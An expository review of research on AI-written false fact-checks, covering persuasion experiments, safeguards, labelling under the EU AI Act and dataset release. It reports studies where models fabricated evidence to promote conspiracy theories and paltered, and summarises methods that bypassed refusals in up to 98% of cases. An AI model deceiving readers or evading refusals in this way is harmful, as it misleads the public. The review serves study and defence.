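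The researchers generated the explanations with GPT-3, the most advanced language model available at the time. They gave it 12 examples from LIAR-PLUS, the dataset of PolitiFact's justifications, followed by a headline and the start of a sentence. The model generated an explanation supporting the headline if the sentence began "This is TRUE because" and one rejecting it if the sentence began "This is FALSE because". The prompts for honest and deceptive explanations therefore used the same examples and differed by one word.

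One false headline stated that Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about any such event. The deceptive explanation claimed it was about to launch a national bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with a stop in Raleigh. Details like these make a false verdict seem well researched.

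A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. The label accounted for about two-thirds of the total effect, perhaps because participants assumed the system had checked the headline.

For true headlines, Danry and colleagues report coefficients of −1.72 for the wrong label and −0.72 for the explanation. The regression includes terms that compare true headlines with false ones, so these coefficients may show how differently belief in the two kinds changed. In that case, belief in true headlines fell by about 1.0 point for the label and 0.4 points for the explanation, still more than it rose for false headlines. If the coefficients were simple drops in belief, they would add up to 2.44 points on a scale only four points wide.

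The paper's title comes from another comparison, which the researchers had not planned. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This difference could come from the limits of the rating scale rather than from deception being more persuasive in itself. Someone who doubts a false headline and rates it 2 out of 5 can lower the rating by only one point when an honest explanation confirms the doubt, but can raise it by three when a deceptive explanation contradicts it.

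In Danry and colleagues' study, logically invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones. The researchers counted an explanation as valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. The bus tour explanation seems invalid, since an organisation could run a bus tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". The study used roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid explanations, so an invalid one probably added only about 0.15 points to the label's effect, and a valid one about 0.5. Readers apparently notice some gaps in an argument, but they have no way to spot an invented fact that fits the conclusion.

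Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking were no less affected by the wrong assessments. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's subject believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation, possibly because they were overconfident.

The false verdicts in these results had passed a strict selection. GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. A program ranked them by relevance and lack of repetition, and the researchers then checked the highest-ranked ones for truth and logic. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues argue that propagandists would also choose their best drafts. Some would, but the CopyCop network published articles with the model's comments still in them.

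The checking also missed an error. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers class the trivia statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and their "deceptive" explanation is that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the honest and deceptive labels are swapped. The figures above come from news headlines and do not depend on this item.

### When an automated fact-checker makes a mistake

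False verdicts can also arise without deliberate deception. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, studied real mistakes made by ED2D, a fact-checking system they had built on GPT-4o. In ED2D, two teams of language-model agents debate a claim, one assigned to argue that it is true and the other that it is false. The teams use evidence from sources such as Wikipedia, and a panel of other agents scores both sides and picks a winner. The scoring does not allow ties, so the system always answers "real" or "fake", even when the evidence is weak.

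Han and colleagues tested ED2D on 448 claims that the website Snopes had checked in the first half of 2025. ED2D was right about 203 of the 252 false claims and 146 of the 196 true ones. They then assigned 100 people to claims that ED2D had judged correctly and another 100 to claims it had got wrong. Each person judged ten true and ten false claims after reading ED2D's verdict and full debate, Snopes's explanation, both, or neither. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

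| Claims | No explanation | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D right | 63.6 | 80.4 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| True, ED2D right | 67.4 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| False, ED2D wrong | 59.6 | 42.0 | 81.2 | 68.0 |
| True, ED2D wrong | 68.8 | 52.0 | 82.8 | 75.6 |

When ED2D was right, it helped people almost as much as Snopes did. When it was wrong about a false claim, people's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 42.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Showing Snopes's explanation beside the wrong verdict raised accuracy to 68.0%, compared with 81.2% for Snopes alone, so the wrong verdict cancelled more than half of the improvement from Snopes.

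This happened even though Han and colleagues had warned participants that some explanations might come from an unreliable AI and had offered bonuses for correct answers. Wrong verdicts did the most damage on political and entertainment claims, and they did more damage on current events than on settled knowledge.

Each combination of group and explanation had only 25 people, so a few unusually trusting or sceptical participants could have shifted a figure by several points. Participants also read the whole debate, including the losing side's arguments. A short verdict would contain less to persuade them, but also less to help them spot the mistake.

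Reading correct debates seems to have had some lasting benefit. People who had read them later judged 75.9% of ten new claims correctly without help, compared with 66.9% for people who had read no explanations. Han and colleagues did not repeat this test with the people who had read wrong verdicts.

### How accurate a fact-checker needs to be

The ED2D results make it possible to estimate whether such a system does more good than harm. Suppose it is right with probability *p*. If a right verdict raises readers' accuracy by *g* points and a wrong one lowers it by *h* points, the average benefit is:

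$$B=p\,g-(1-p)\,h$$

For false claims, *g* is 80.4 − 63.6 = 16.8 and *h* is 59.6 − 42.0 = 17.6. ED2D judged 80.6% of false claims correctly (*p*), so the benefit is 0.806 × 16.8 − 0.194 × 17.6, or about 10 percentage points. For true claims, *p* is 74.5%, *g* is 13.8 and *h* is 16.8, so the benefit is about 6 points.

Setting *B* to zero gives the accuracy at which the gains and losses cancel out:

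$$p^*=\frac{h}{g+h}$$

By this measure, a fact-checker would leave readers better off than no fact-checker if its accuracy were above 51% for false claims and 55% for true ones, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

The calculation assumes that the claims participants saw were typical of those ED2D gets right and wrong, that people read every verdict, and that they react the same way whatever the system's past record. It also gives losing a correct belief the same weight as gaining one, which would be wrong if the false belief led someone to refuse a vaccine. The margin of error on each benefit would be about six points if all 250 judgements behind each percentage were independent. The true margin is wider because each person made ten of those judgements, so the benefit for true claims could be close to zero.

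ED2D looks less useful when compared with Snopes. With the same weighting, Snopes's explanations raised accuracy by about 22 points for false claims and 20 for true ones. Showing readers both explanations raised it by about 21 and 20 points. Adding ED2D to a professional fact-check made almost no difference on average, because the occasional large losses cancelled out the frequent small gains. ED2D is therefore useful mainly for claims that no professional has checked.

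None of this applies when an operator chooses which verdicts to falsify. The operator could keep a system accurate on most subjects and falsify its verdicts on one. The system's average accuracy would remain high, and its good record might even make the false verdicts more convincing.

### Errors on true claims

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people a popular language model's verdicts on political headlines. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans did help.

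The likely reason is that the model, ChatGPT, labelled only 15% of true headlines as true (He, Horne and Nevo, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…*, 2026). Someone who relied on it would have had little help recognising accurate news.

DeVerna and colleagues also let some participants choose whether to see the model's verdicts. Those who chose to see them were more likely to believe false headlines, but not true ones, and more willing to share both. The verdicts were not necessarily the cause, because people who ask for a fact-check may differ from those who don't.

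He, Horne and Nevo tested a much better fact-checker, GPT-5.1 with web search, on 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with the chatbot, and then rated their trust again. The chatbot began with a verdict and kept its first answer under 300 words. Some versions leaned to the political left and others to the right, but this slant made little difference to the results. The chatbot was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the version, the experiment and the kind of headline.

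The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, right verdict | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrong verdict | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, right verdict | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, wrong verdict | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict changed trust about as much as a right one. Under the break-even formula, the required accuracy is about 50% for true headlines and between 24% and 37% for false ones, excluding cases in which the chatbot gave no clear answer. These chatbots were much more accurate than that on both kinds of headline, so they helped on balance.

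A cautious answer could also do harm. When the chatbot answered "Unverifiable", trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in the first experiment, though it rose by 0.19 in the second. Trust in false headlines fell in both, by 0.49 and 0.66 points. Some readers seem to treat "Unverifiable" as a weaker form of "false".

In the ED2D experiment, wrong verdicts lowered belief in true claims by 1.33 points on a seven-point scale but raised belief in false claims by only 0.64. People may find it easier to doubt a claim than to accept one. This would help fake fact-checkers such as War on Fakes, which dismiss accurate reports as staged or invented.

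### Whether readers learn to distrust a bad source

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that unless someone told readers the right answers, they kept trusting a source that repeatedly misled them.

The participants were psychology students, who first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. In one experiment, the assistant argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average). The table shows how often it changed the student's mind in that fifth conversation.

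| Feedback to students | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| None | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students became much warier of an assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect (the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). People reading verdicts on social media usually get no feedback either. They look at a fact-check because they don't know the answer, and often nobody tells them later whether it was right.

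The students' prior knowledge gave them some protection against false arguments. In their opening conversations, about questions they had answered confidently, the assistant persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. These figures combine two earlier experiments and cover only questions on which the student and assistant disagreed. Later in the same experiments, on questions the students were unsure about, the assistant was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

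### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 could take part. A language model then argued for or against the theory in a conversation, and participants rated their belief again.

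In the first, second and fourth experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they required it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. The table shows the average change in belief.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
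| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, required to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as persuasive for the theories as against them, and its normal safeguards made little difference. A separate fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories false, so the model was nearly always misleading people when it argued for one. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84).

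True arguments had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory shifted the beliefs of 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it shifted only 7% that far. False arguments persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while true ones led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

#### Requiring the truth

The instruction to be truthful reduced the effect of arguments for the theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, while arguments against them lost little of their effect. The share of false statements in the arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

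The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, despite being told to. It often began to set out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but was only 64% as persuasive as the standard version.

Much of the remaining effect seems to come from paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. The model could pick suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put true statements side by side to imply a false conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate statements, the standard model raised belief by 11.5 points.

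Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, should be even easier in a verdict. A reply of two or three sentences has to leave out most of the evidence, so an omission doesn't look suspicious.

One model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. It followed the instruction in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined to take part in 15.6%, so belief fell by 14.0 points instead of rising. Only 3.6% of its statements in these conversations were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since appeared, so these figures are not a guide to how current ones behave, but they show that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions.

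#### Correction and sharing

Costello and colleagues also tested whether a correction could undo the damage. After the model argued for a theory, participants read a notice that it might have used false information, then had a second conversation in which another model rebutted the first model's false statements. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left it 5.8 points below where it started.

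These conditions were very favourable for a correction, because it came immediately and the correcting model had the full text of the earlier conversation. Someone misled by a reply on social media may see a correction much later or not at all. In the ED2D experiment, people who saw a wrong verdict beside Snopes's explanation did better than people who saw neither, but worse than those who saw Snopes's explanation alone.

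The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social-media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it. After the model argued against a theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. Arguing for a theory had much less effect. The share who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points after a conversation with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

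People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, since sharing something false can hurt their reputation. Nobody published the posts, so this is evidence only of what people intended to do. It suggests that a false verdict may mislead readers without many of them spreading it.

### From a conversation to a single reply

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote each participant an average of 820 to 2,580 words, depending on the experiment. A restyled verdict is only 50 to 60 words long, and readers' objections usually go unanswered. Experiments on political persuasion give some idea of how much of the effect a shorter format would lose.

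*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared the persuasive effect of AI conversations with that of a single 200-word message. Conversations were more persuasive than the message by 2.94 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as the conversations did. A single message can therefore be persuasive, although the messages in this study were more than three times as long as a typical restyled verdict.

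In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI systems were in conversation when their messages were shortened. The systems normally wrote 294 words at a time and moved opinions on British political issues by nearly 14 points. When the researchers limited them to about 55 words a message and to human writing speed, the effect fell to about 10 points, no better than that of elite human debaters who had practised against the AI.

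Messages of 55 words can persuade people, but each conversation contained about six of them. The number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, or about two per message. Across all the human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted very well how much opinions changed, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. A verdict has room for only a few claims, which should limit its effect whether it is true or false.

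Readers were poor at spotting the inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A short false reply would therefore persuade less than a long one because it contains less, but the falsehood would be no easier to spot.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One false reply would presumably have little effect after that long, unless the reader kept seeing the same claim elsewhere.

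The smallest effects come from a field experiment with 3,160 participants, reported by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used a normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

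Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a simple vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert arguments would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The covert mentions took up a median of 54 words in each conversation where they appeared, about the length of a restyled verdict.

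The effect was small partly because 40% of participants never came across the arguments, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage talk about the economy. But the estimated effect on people who did was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which guarantee that people receive a persuasive message, probably overstate its effect in everyday use.

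The same criticism applies to the experiments on false verdicts. Danry and colleagues' explanations were about as short as real verdicts, but participants had to look at each one and immediately decide whether to change their rating, whereas people scrolling through social media may not read a reply at all. Participants also knew that the explanations came from an AI system meant to assess information, which has an authority that an unknown account lacks. Even the accurate user corrections that Altay and colleagues tested had only small effects on belief, and there is no obvious reason why false ones would have larger effects.

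Velez and colleagues' participants were talking about something else when the chatbot mentioned basic income, but a verdict appears directly under the claim it discusses, where some readers are already wondering whether the claim is true. A false verdict therefore probably affects its readers more than a passing mention does, but less than a long conversation.

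## Safeguards, disclosure and the decision to publish

Vetted sources and human review help operators who want accurate verdicts. To stop operators who don't, developers have to rely on models refusing the work or on someone detecting the output afterwards. Disclosure is a separate question, because none of these measures determines whether readers learn that a machine wrote the reply.

### Vetted sources and visible citations

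A program that searches only a vetted collection won't pick up fabricated pages like those Wan and colleagues used to mislead language models, but it will find evidence for fewer claims. Even in a collection of pages that Full Fact's staff had linked to, the best search found nothing relevant for almost a third of claims.

New rumours are harder still. Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 people at 29 fact-checking organisations between October 2023 and January 2024 for *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*. One interviewee, who develops AI tools, complained that academic tests are always retrospective. Evidence against an old claim is easy to find now, but much of it probably wasn't available when the claim first appeared.

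Visible citations let readers check a verdict against its source. They also expose invented sources, which one participant said had made ChatGPT's output "largely unusable". But few people on social media open links, so citations mainly help the journalists, note raters and unusually careful readers who do.

A famous name in a citation is weak evidence that a claim is true. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write misleading news articles. When the models invented a story from scratch, they tended to name real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, alongside invented experts and contact details. Articles that looked better sourced named more real people and organisations, but their claims were hardly any more likely to be true, so confirming that a cited institution exists is not enough to detect a false claim.

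Publishers can also sign their work. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes C2PA, a standard for attaching a cryptographic record of origin to a file. The standard has covered plain text since December 2025. A signature could show that a verdict came from Full Fact and not an imitator. However, the Russian-founded Global Fact-Checking Network could sign its articles just as easily. Loth and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, that a signature proves who issued a text, not whether it is true.

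### Human review before posting

Everyone Wolfe and Mitra interviewed considered it essential that a person review AI output before publication. For some tasks, the checking cancelled out any time saved. One participant said that when ChatGPT answers a question, "it's just as quick for us to go and find it".

Two participants said that 90% accuracy was not good enough, and another said "it's hard for us to come back from a big mistake". In the experiments on automated fact-checkers, a system needed to be right only a little over half the time to leave readers better off on average. But that average benefit does little to reassure an organisation that publishes one false verdict in every ten under its own name.

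How long review takes depends on what the reviewer has to do. X allows its most successful AI writers to submit 500 notes a day. VerMouth's annotators, who mostly compared each reply with a verdict Full Fact had already written, would need about seven hours to edit 500 emotional replies. Experts spent eight minutes on each reply to a hateful post, and at that rate 500 replies would take 67 hours, a full day's work for more than eight people. Reviewing everything is therefore realistic for a fact-checking organisation that posts a few dozen replies a day, but not for a system meant to answer every misleading post on a platform.

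Reviewers can also miss errors that their instructions don't cover. For example, they missed that VerMouth's reply about vaccine liability did not dispute an invented court ruling.

Many fact-checkers have responded by keeping AI away from the verdict. Wolfe and Mitra's participants already used it for transcription, translation and tidying text. One imagined fine-tuning a model on past fact-checks to write first drafts, but many were deeply uncomfortable with AI writing fact-checks at all. Dierickx, Lindén and Dang-Nguyen report in *Part of the problem and part of the solution* that fact-checkers in Denmark are allowed to use generative AI only for tasks such as translating emails and improving written text, not for gathering evidence.

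Models have become much more accurate since those interviews, but this saves reviewers less work than one might expect. They don't know which verdicts are wrong, so they still have to read them all.

### Refusals and open models

Companies that offer models over the internet train them to refuse some requests. Huang and colleagues measured how often this works by asking models either to invent a misleading article on a topic or to rewrite an accurate article so that it misled. When asked plainly, the models complied with 31.9% of requests to invent an article and 15.0% of requests to rewrite one.

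Huang and colleagues got past these refusals with six other methods, taken from earlier research on misinformation and on defeating safeguards. The least effective worked about 47% of the time on both tasks, and the most effective worked more than 98% of the time. Someone who has read the research can therefore get past the refusals, although they still stop people who ask once and give up.

These safeguards are even less likely to stop someone who wants a false verdict restyled. A request to rephrase a false verdict as a polite reply looks as harmless as the request used to create VerMouth, and nothing in it would prompt a refusal unless the model detects that the verdict is false.

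Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no company can see their requests or close their account. They can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing requests, or download a copy that someone else has already altered. Chong and colleagues and the CopyCop network both used models without safety training.

The summarisation models in the older verdict pipeline, such as PEGASUS, have no built-in refusals that someone would need to remove before misusing them. If someone gives PEGASUS a false article, it will summarise it.

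### Detection afterwards

Once a false verdict is public, someone has to notice it and check it. *VEX-Bench* mostly measures how hard that check looks to someone deciding what to investigate. It covers 5,880 articles, one for every combination of seven models, seven ways of asking, two tasks and 60 topics.

A language model rated each article from 1 to 5 on five qualities: how many checkable claims it contains, how much harm it could do, how authoritative its sources look, how closely it resembles real journalism and how much work a check would take. Huang and colleagues adjusted the model's instructions until its ratings agreed reasonably well with those of two people. The overall score is:

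$$\text{VEX}=s\times r\times\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+D_5}{5}$$

Here *s* is the share of outputs in the required format, *r* is the share that are not refusals, and *D*₁ to *D*₅ are the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Plain requests to invent an article scored 0.08, and the most effective method scored 0.69. Most of that gap comes from refusals, since ratings of the finished articles averaged 0.58 and 0.70 respectively. The formula may count some refusals twice, because refusals are often not in the required format either.

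The ratings are based on appearances, since neither the model nor the two people looked anything up. For a more direct measure, Huang and colleagues had an AI agent search the web and check the claims in each article. The table shows the average cost per article, in US cents, for four of the seven models.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
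| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| Average of all seven | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The ratio of 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast is due more to the model's low price than to the difficulty of checking its articles. Checking an article cost 15 to 22 cents whichever model wrote it, while the cost of writing one varied more than thirtyfold. Even 22 cents is far less than the cost of several hours of a professional's time. But the agent could search only public web pages, and some articles made claims it could not settle without an expert or private records.

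The rewritten articles most resemble a misleading verdict, because both start from an accurate text. With four of the seven methods, the agent found support for more than 70% of the rewritten articles' claims, compared with about 96% in the originals. A checker who samples a few claims from such an article could easily find them all correct. A 50-word verdict has fewer claims to check, but it may mislead by leaving something out.

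Readers are unlikely to do this work themselves. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Giovanni Spitale and co-authors in which people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. Loth and colleagues likewise report that people struggle to distinguish GPT-4's text from human writing. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were also poor at recognising falsehoods, which is a different skill.

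Software that recognises AI writing would not solve the problem either. In an automated fact-checking system, a machine writes both true and false verdicts, so knowing that a machine wrote a reply does little to help readers decide whether to believe it. The experts Loth and colleagues surveyed were sceptical of purely technical detection and preferred regulation and records of origin. Loth and colleagues themselves expect that detection will have to rely on how accounts behave instead of what each message says. That could expose a network of accounts posting similar replies, but probably not a single account posting a few.

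### Sympathy from nobody

A reply can be accurate about vaccines and still mislead people about its author, as VerMouth's condolences would if an automated account posted them. This matters even if readers never find out, because people reasonably give weight to a stranger who has taken the trouble to respond, and several friendly replies may look like several people who independently disagree with the post. An operator who runs all of those accounts has created a false impression of public opinion using only accurate facts. If readers do find out, they may also become suspicious of corrections from real people.

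The simplest remedy is to label the reply as automated. An operator could also stop the account from writing as if it were a person, for example by replacing "I can't even begin to imagine the pain" with a plain statement that losing someone is painful. That would keep some of the kindness without implying that a person feels it.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory. Article 50(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, applies to anyone who uses AI in a professional capacity to generate or alter text, then publishes it to inform people about "matters of public interest". They must disclose their use of AI. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

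The European Commission (2026) explained these terms in guidelines issued in July. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, which excludes a small private chat. Matters of public interest include politics, public health and consumer safety. One example of text that needs a label is an AI-generated storm warning on a weather institute's social-media profile, so a public reply about vaccines would almost certainly need one too.

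The review has to be substantial. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts. Correcting grammar or having another AI system check the text doesn't count. The name or role of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find, along with contact details. An account posing as an ordinary member of the public would have difficulty providing this information.

The guidelines contain no example of a fact-checking reply, but they suggest these answers:

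| How the reply is written and posted | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| An organisation's automated account posts it without review. | Yes |
| A fact-checker checks a model's draft, and the organisation takes editorial responsibility. | No |
| A fact-checker approves a verdict, then a model restyles it and nobody checks the result. | Yes, if the change is substantive |
| A private individual uses AI to write a reply and posts it. | No |

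The third case describes VerMouth's method without its annotators. Under the guidelines, a text that AI reformulates after an editor has approved it counts as AI-generated, and any "substantive" change cancels the exemption. Restyling has added a compensation scheme to one verdict and removed the mention of a misquotation from another, so it would be risky for an operator to assume that a restyled verdict differs only in tone and still qualifies for the exemption.

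According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the law does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. This leaves a large gap because such people do most social correction, and they can post machine-written sympathy without labelling it.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It also requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it, though those with systems already on the market had until 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The threat of a fine may persuade a news organisation or a technology company to comply, but a covert network like CopyCop has no reason to label its work. The labelling rule does not require the text to be true, and the exemption depends on the reviewer's honesty as well as their knowledge.

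### Whether a label weakens a correction

The best evidence on persuasion suggests that operators can disclose that a machine wrote a correction without leading people to dismiss it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about who wrote it. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

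*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which a representative sample of British adults thought a news article was less accurate if it carried an AI label, though the label had limited effects beyond that. Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether labels affect credibility, possibly because most relied on volunteers who were not representative of the public.

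Labels can also mislead. In an experiment with images, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people became less likely to believe true claims when the accompanying picture had an AI label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research on labels and describes the same problem. It also reports that people became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. They seem to have taken the label as a warning that the claim might be false, and its absence as reassurance. If readers treat verdicts the same way, labelling honest automated corrections could help a propagandist who leaves the label off.

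None of the experiments above tested a correction. In several experiments on automated fact-checking, participants knew they were reading an AI system's work and still changed their minds. Raters on X also found labelled AI notes about as helpful as human ones. Labelled corrections can therefore still work, although these studies didn't compare them with unlabelled ones.

Disclosing AI authorship may weaken a sympathetic reply more than a factual one. Loth and colleagues cite research by Nakano and others, which found that disclosure generally makes the writer seem less trustworthy, competent and warm, though people who know more about AI mind less. VerMouth's emotional replies depend on warmth. If a label removes most of their advantage over a neutral verdict, that advantage came from readers' mistaken belief that a person was comforting them, and an honest operator should give it up.

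The finding that people are just as persuaded by a message labelled as machine-written also has a consequence for misinformation. If it holds, a label will not protect them from a false verdict.

### The argument over release

The one-paragraph ethics statement in the 2023 VerMouth paper mentions the common fear that people could use language models on social media to undermine democracy, and presents the dataset as a way to counter this. It doesn't discuss how someone might misuse the dataset, although half of its texts are invented posts, many of them misleading.

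In a 2026 thesis, Russo accepts that the components of a fact-checking pipeline could also generate persuasive disinformation, but gives two reasons for publishing the data, code and fine-tuned models anyway. The first is that malicious actors will pursue their goals whatever researchers do. The second is that open release lets fact-checkers and civil society groups everywhere use the defences, not just a few wealthy institutions. Russo also says that these systems should assist professionals, not replace them, but nobody can enforce that condition on people who download the files.

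The decision to publish should take into account how much easier a particular release would make the work of malicious actors, which depends on what they can already do without it. The argument that such people will always exist is not enough, because it would justify publishing anything.

Publishing VerMouth's misleading posts probably adds very little to what someone spreading misinformation could already do. ChatGPT wrote them from prompts of two or three short sentences, and the annotators left about four in five of the social-media posts unchanged. Anyone with access to a similar model in 2023 could have produced thousands more, and current models would write them better.

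The annotators did far more work on the verdicts, so the verdicts offer something that a model alone did not. A propagandist could fine-tune a model on them to learn a natural, friendly tone, then give it false articles to summarise. But Danry and colleagues got convincing deceptive explanations out of GPT-3 with only 12 of PolitiFact's justifications as examples. Their experiment shows that published fact-checking data can be used to write falsehoods, and that keeping most of a dataset private would not prevent this. PolitiFact publishes its verdicts on its website, so 12 examples will always be available.

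Russo's argument about defenders has better support. Most of the organisations in Wolfe and Mitra's interviews had little money for AI. One participant, from a seven-person organisation, could not afford a tool that a richer fact-checker had developed. Another preferred open models because sensitive investigative material would stay in-house. But participants also struggled to hire anyone with the skills to use AI, so a free dataset may benefit university researchers more than the small organisations Russo has in mind.

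#### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI faced a similar decision in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the smallest of four versions first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

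The delay gave researchers time to study the risks. One group showed that fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist writing made it produce similar text, which suggested that the choice of training data could matter as much as the model. But in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full model, two recent master's graduates published their own copy of it.

It is hard to say whether the caution over releasing GPT-2 was justified. The lack of known misuse may mean that the fears were exaggerated, that the model was not good enough to be worth misusing, or that nobody could recognise its output. The benefits of release are easier to trace. For example, a 2020 project used GPT-2 to write replies to hate speech, which people then edited. Russo and colleagues adapted this method for VerMouth.

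Staged release also works better for a model than for a dataset. OpenAI could release a weaker version of GPT-2 first, but a tenth of VerMouth would still contain more than a thousand misleading posts. Researchers who want to be cautious with a dataset therefore have to decide which parts to hold back.

#### The case for holding back the posts

The posts are the obvious part to restrict, because they are finished texts, with invented bereavements and angry hashtags, that someone could copy without knowing how to use a language model. Companies that collect training data from the web may also pick up the posts without the verdicts that answer them. A model trained on VerMouth to correct misinformation only has to write the verdicts, so a researcher could publish those with Full Fact's original claims and let people apply for access to the posts.

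Restricting access to the emotional posts would have drawbacks. Without them, nobody could have discovered how badly keyword search performs on emotional wording, or trained a model to reply to it. Applications also take time to assess, and a small fact-checking organisation without a university partner might find it harder to get approval. The restriction would have offered little protection, since ChatGPT could write similar posts on request. On balance, Russo and colleagues' decision to publish seems reasonable, but they should have made this argument in their paper. Restricting the posts now would achieve almost nothing, because the dataset has been public since 2023.

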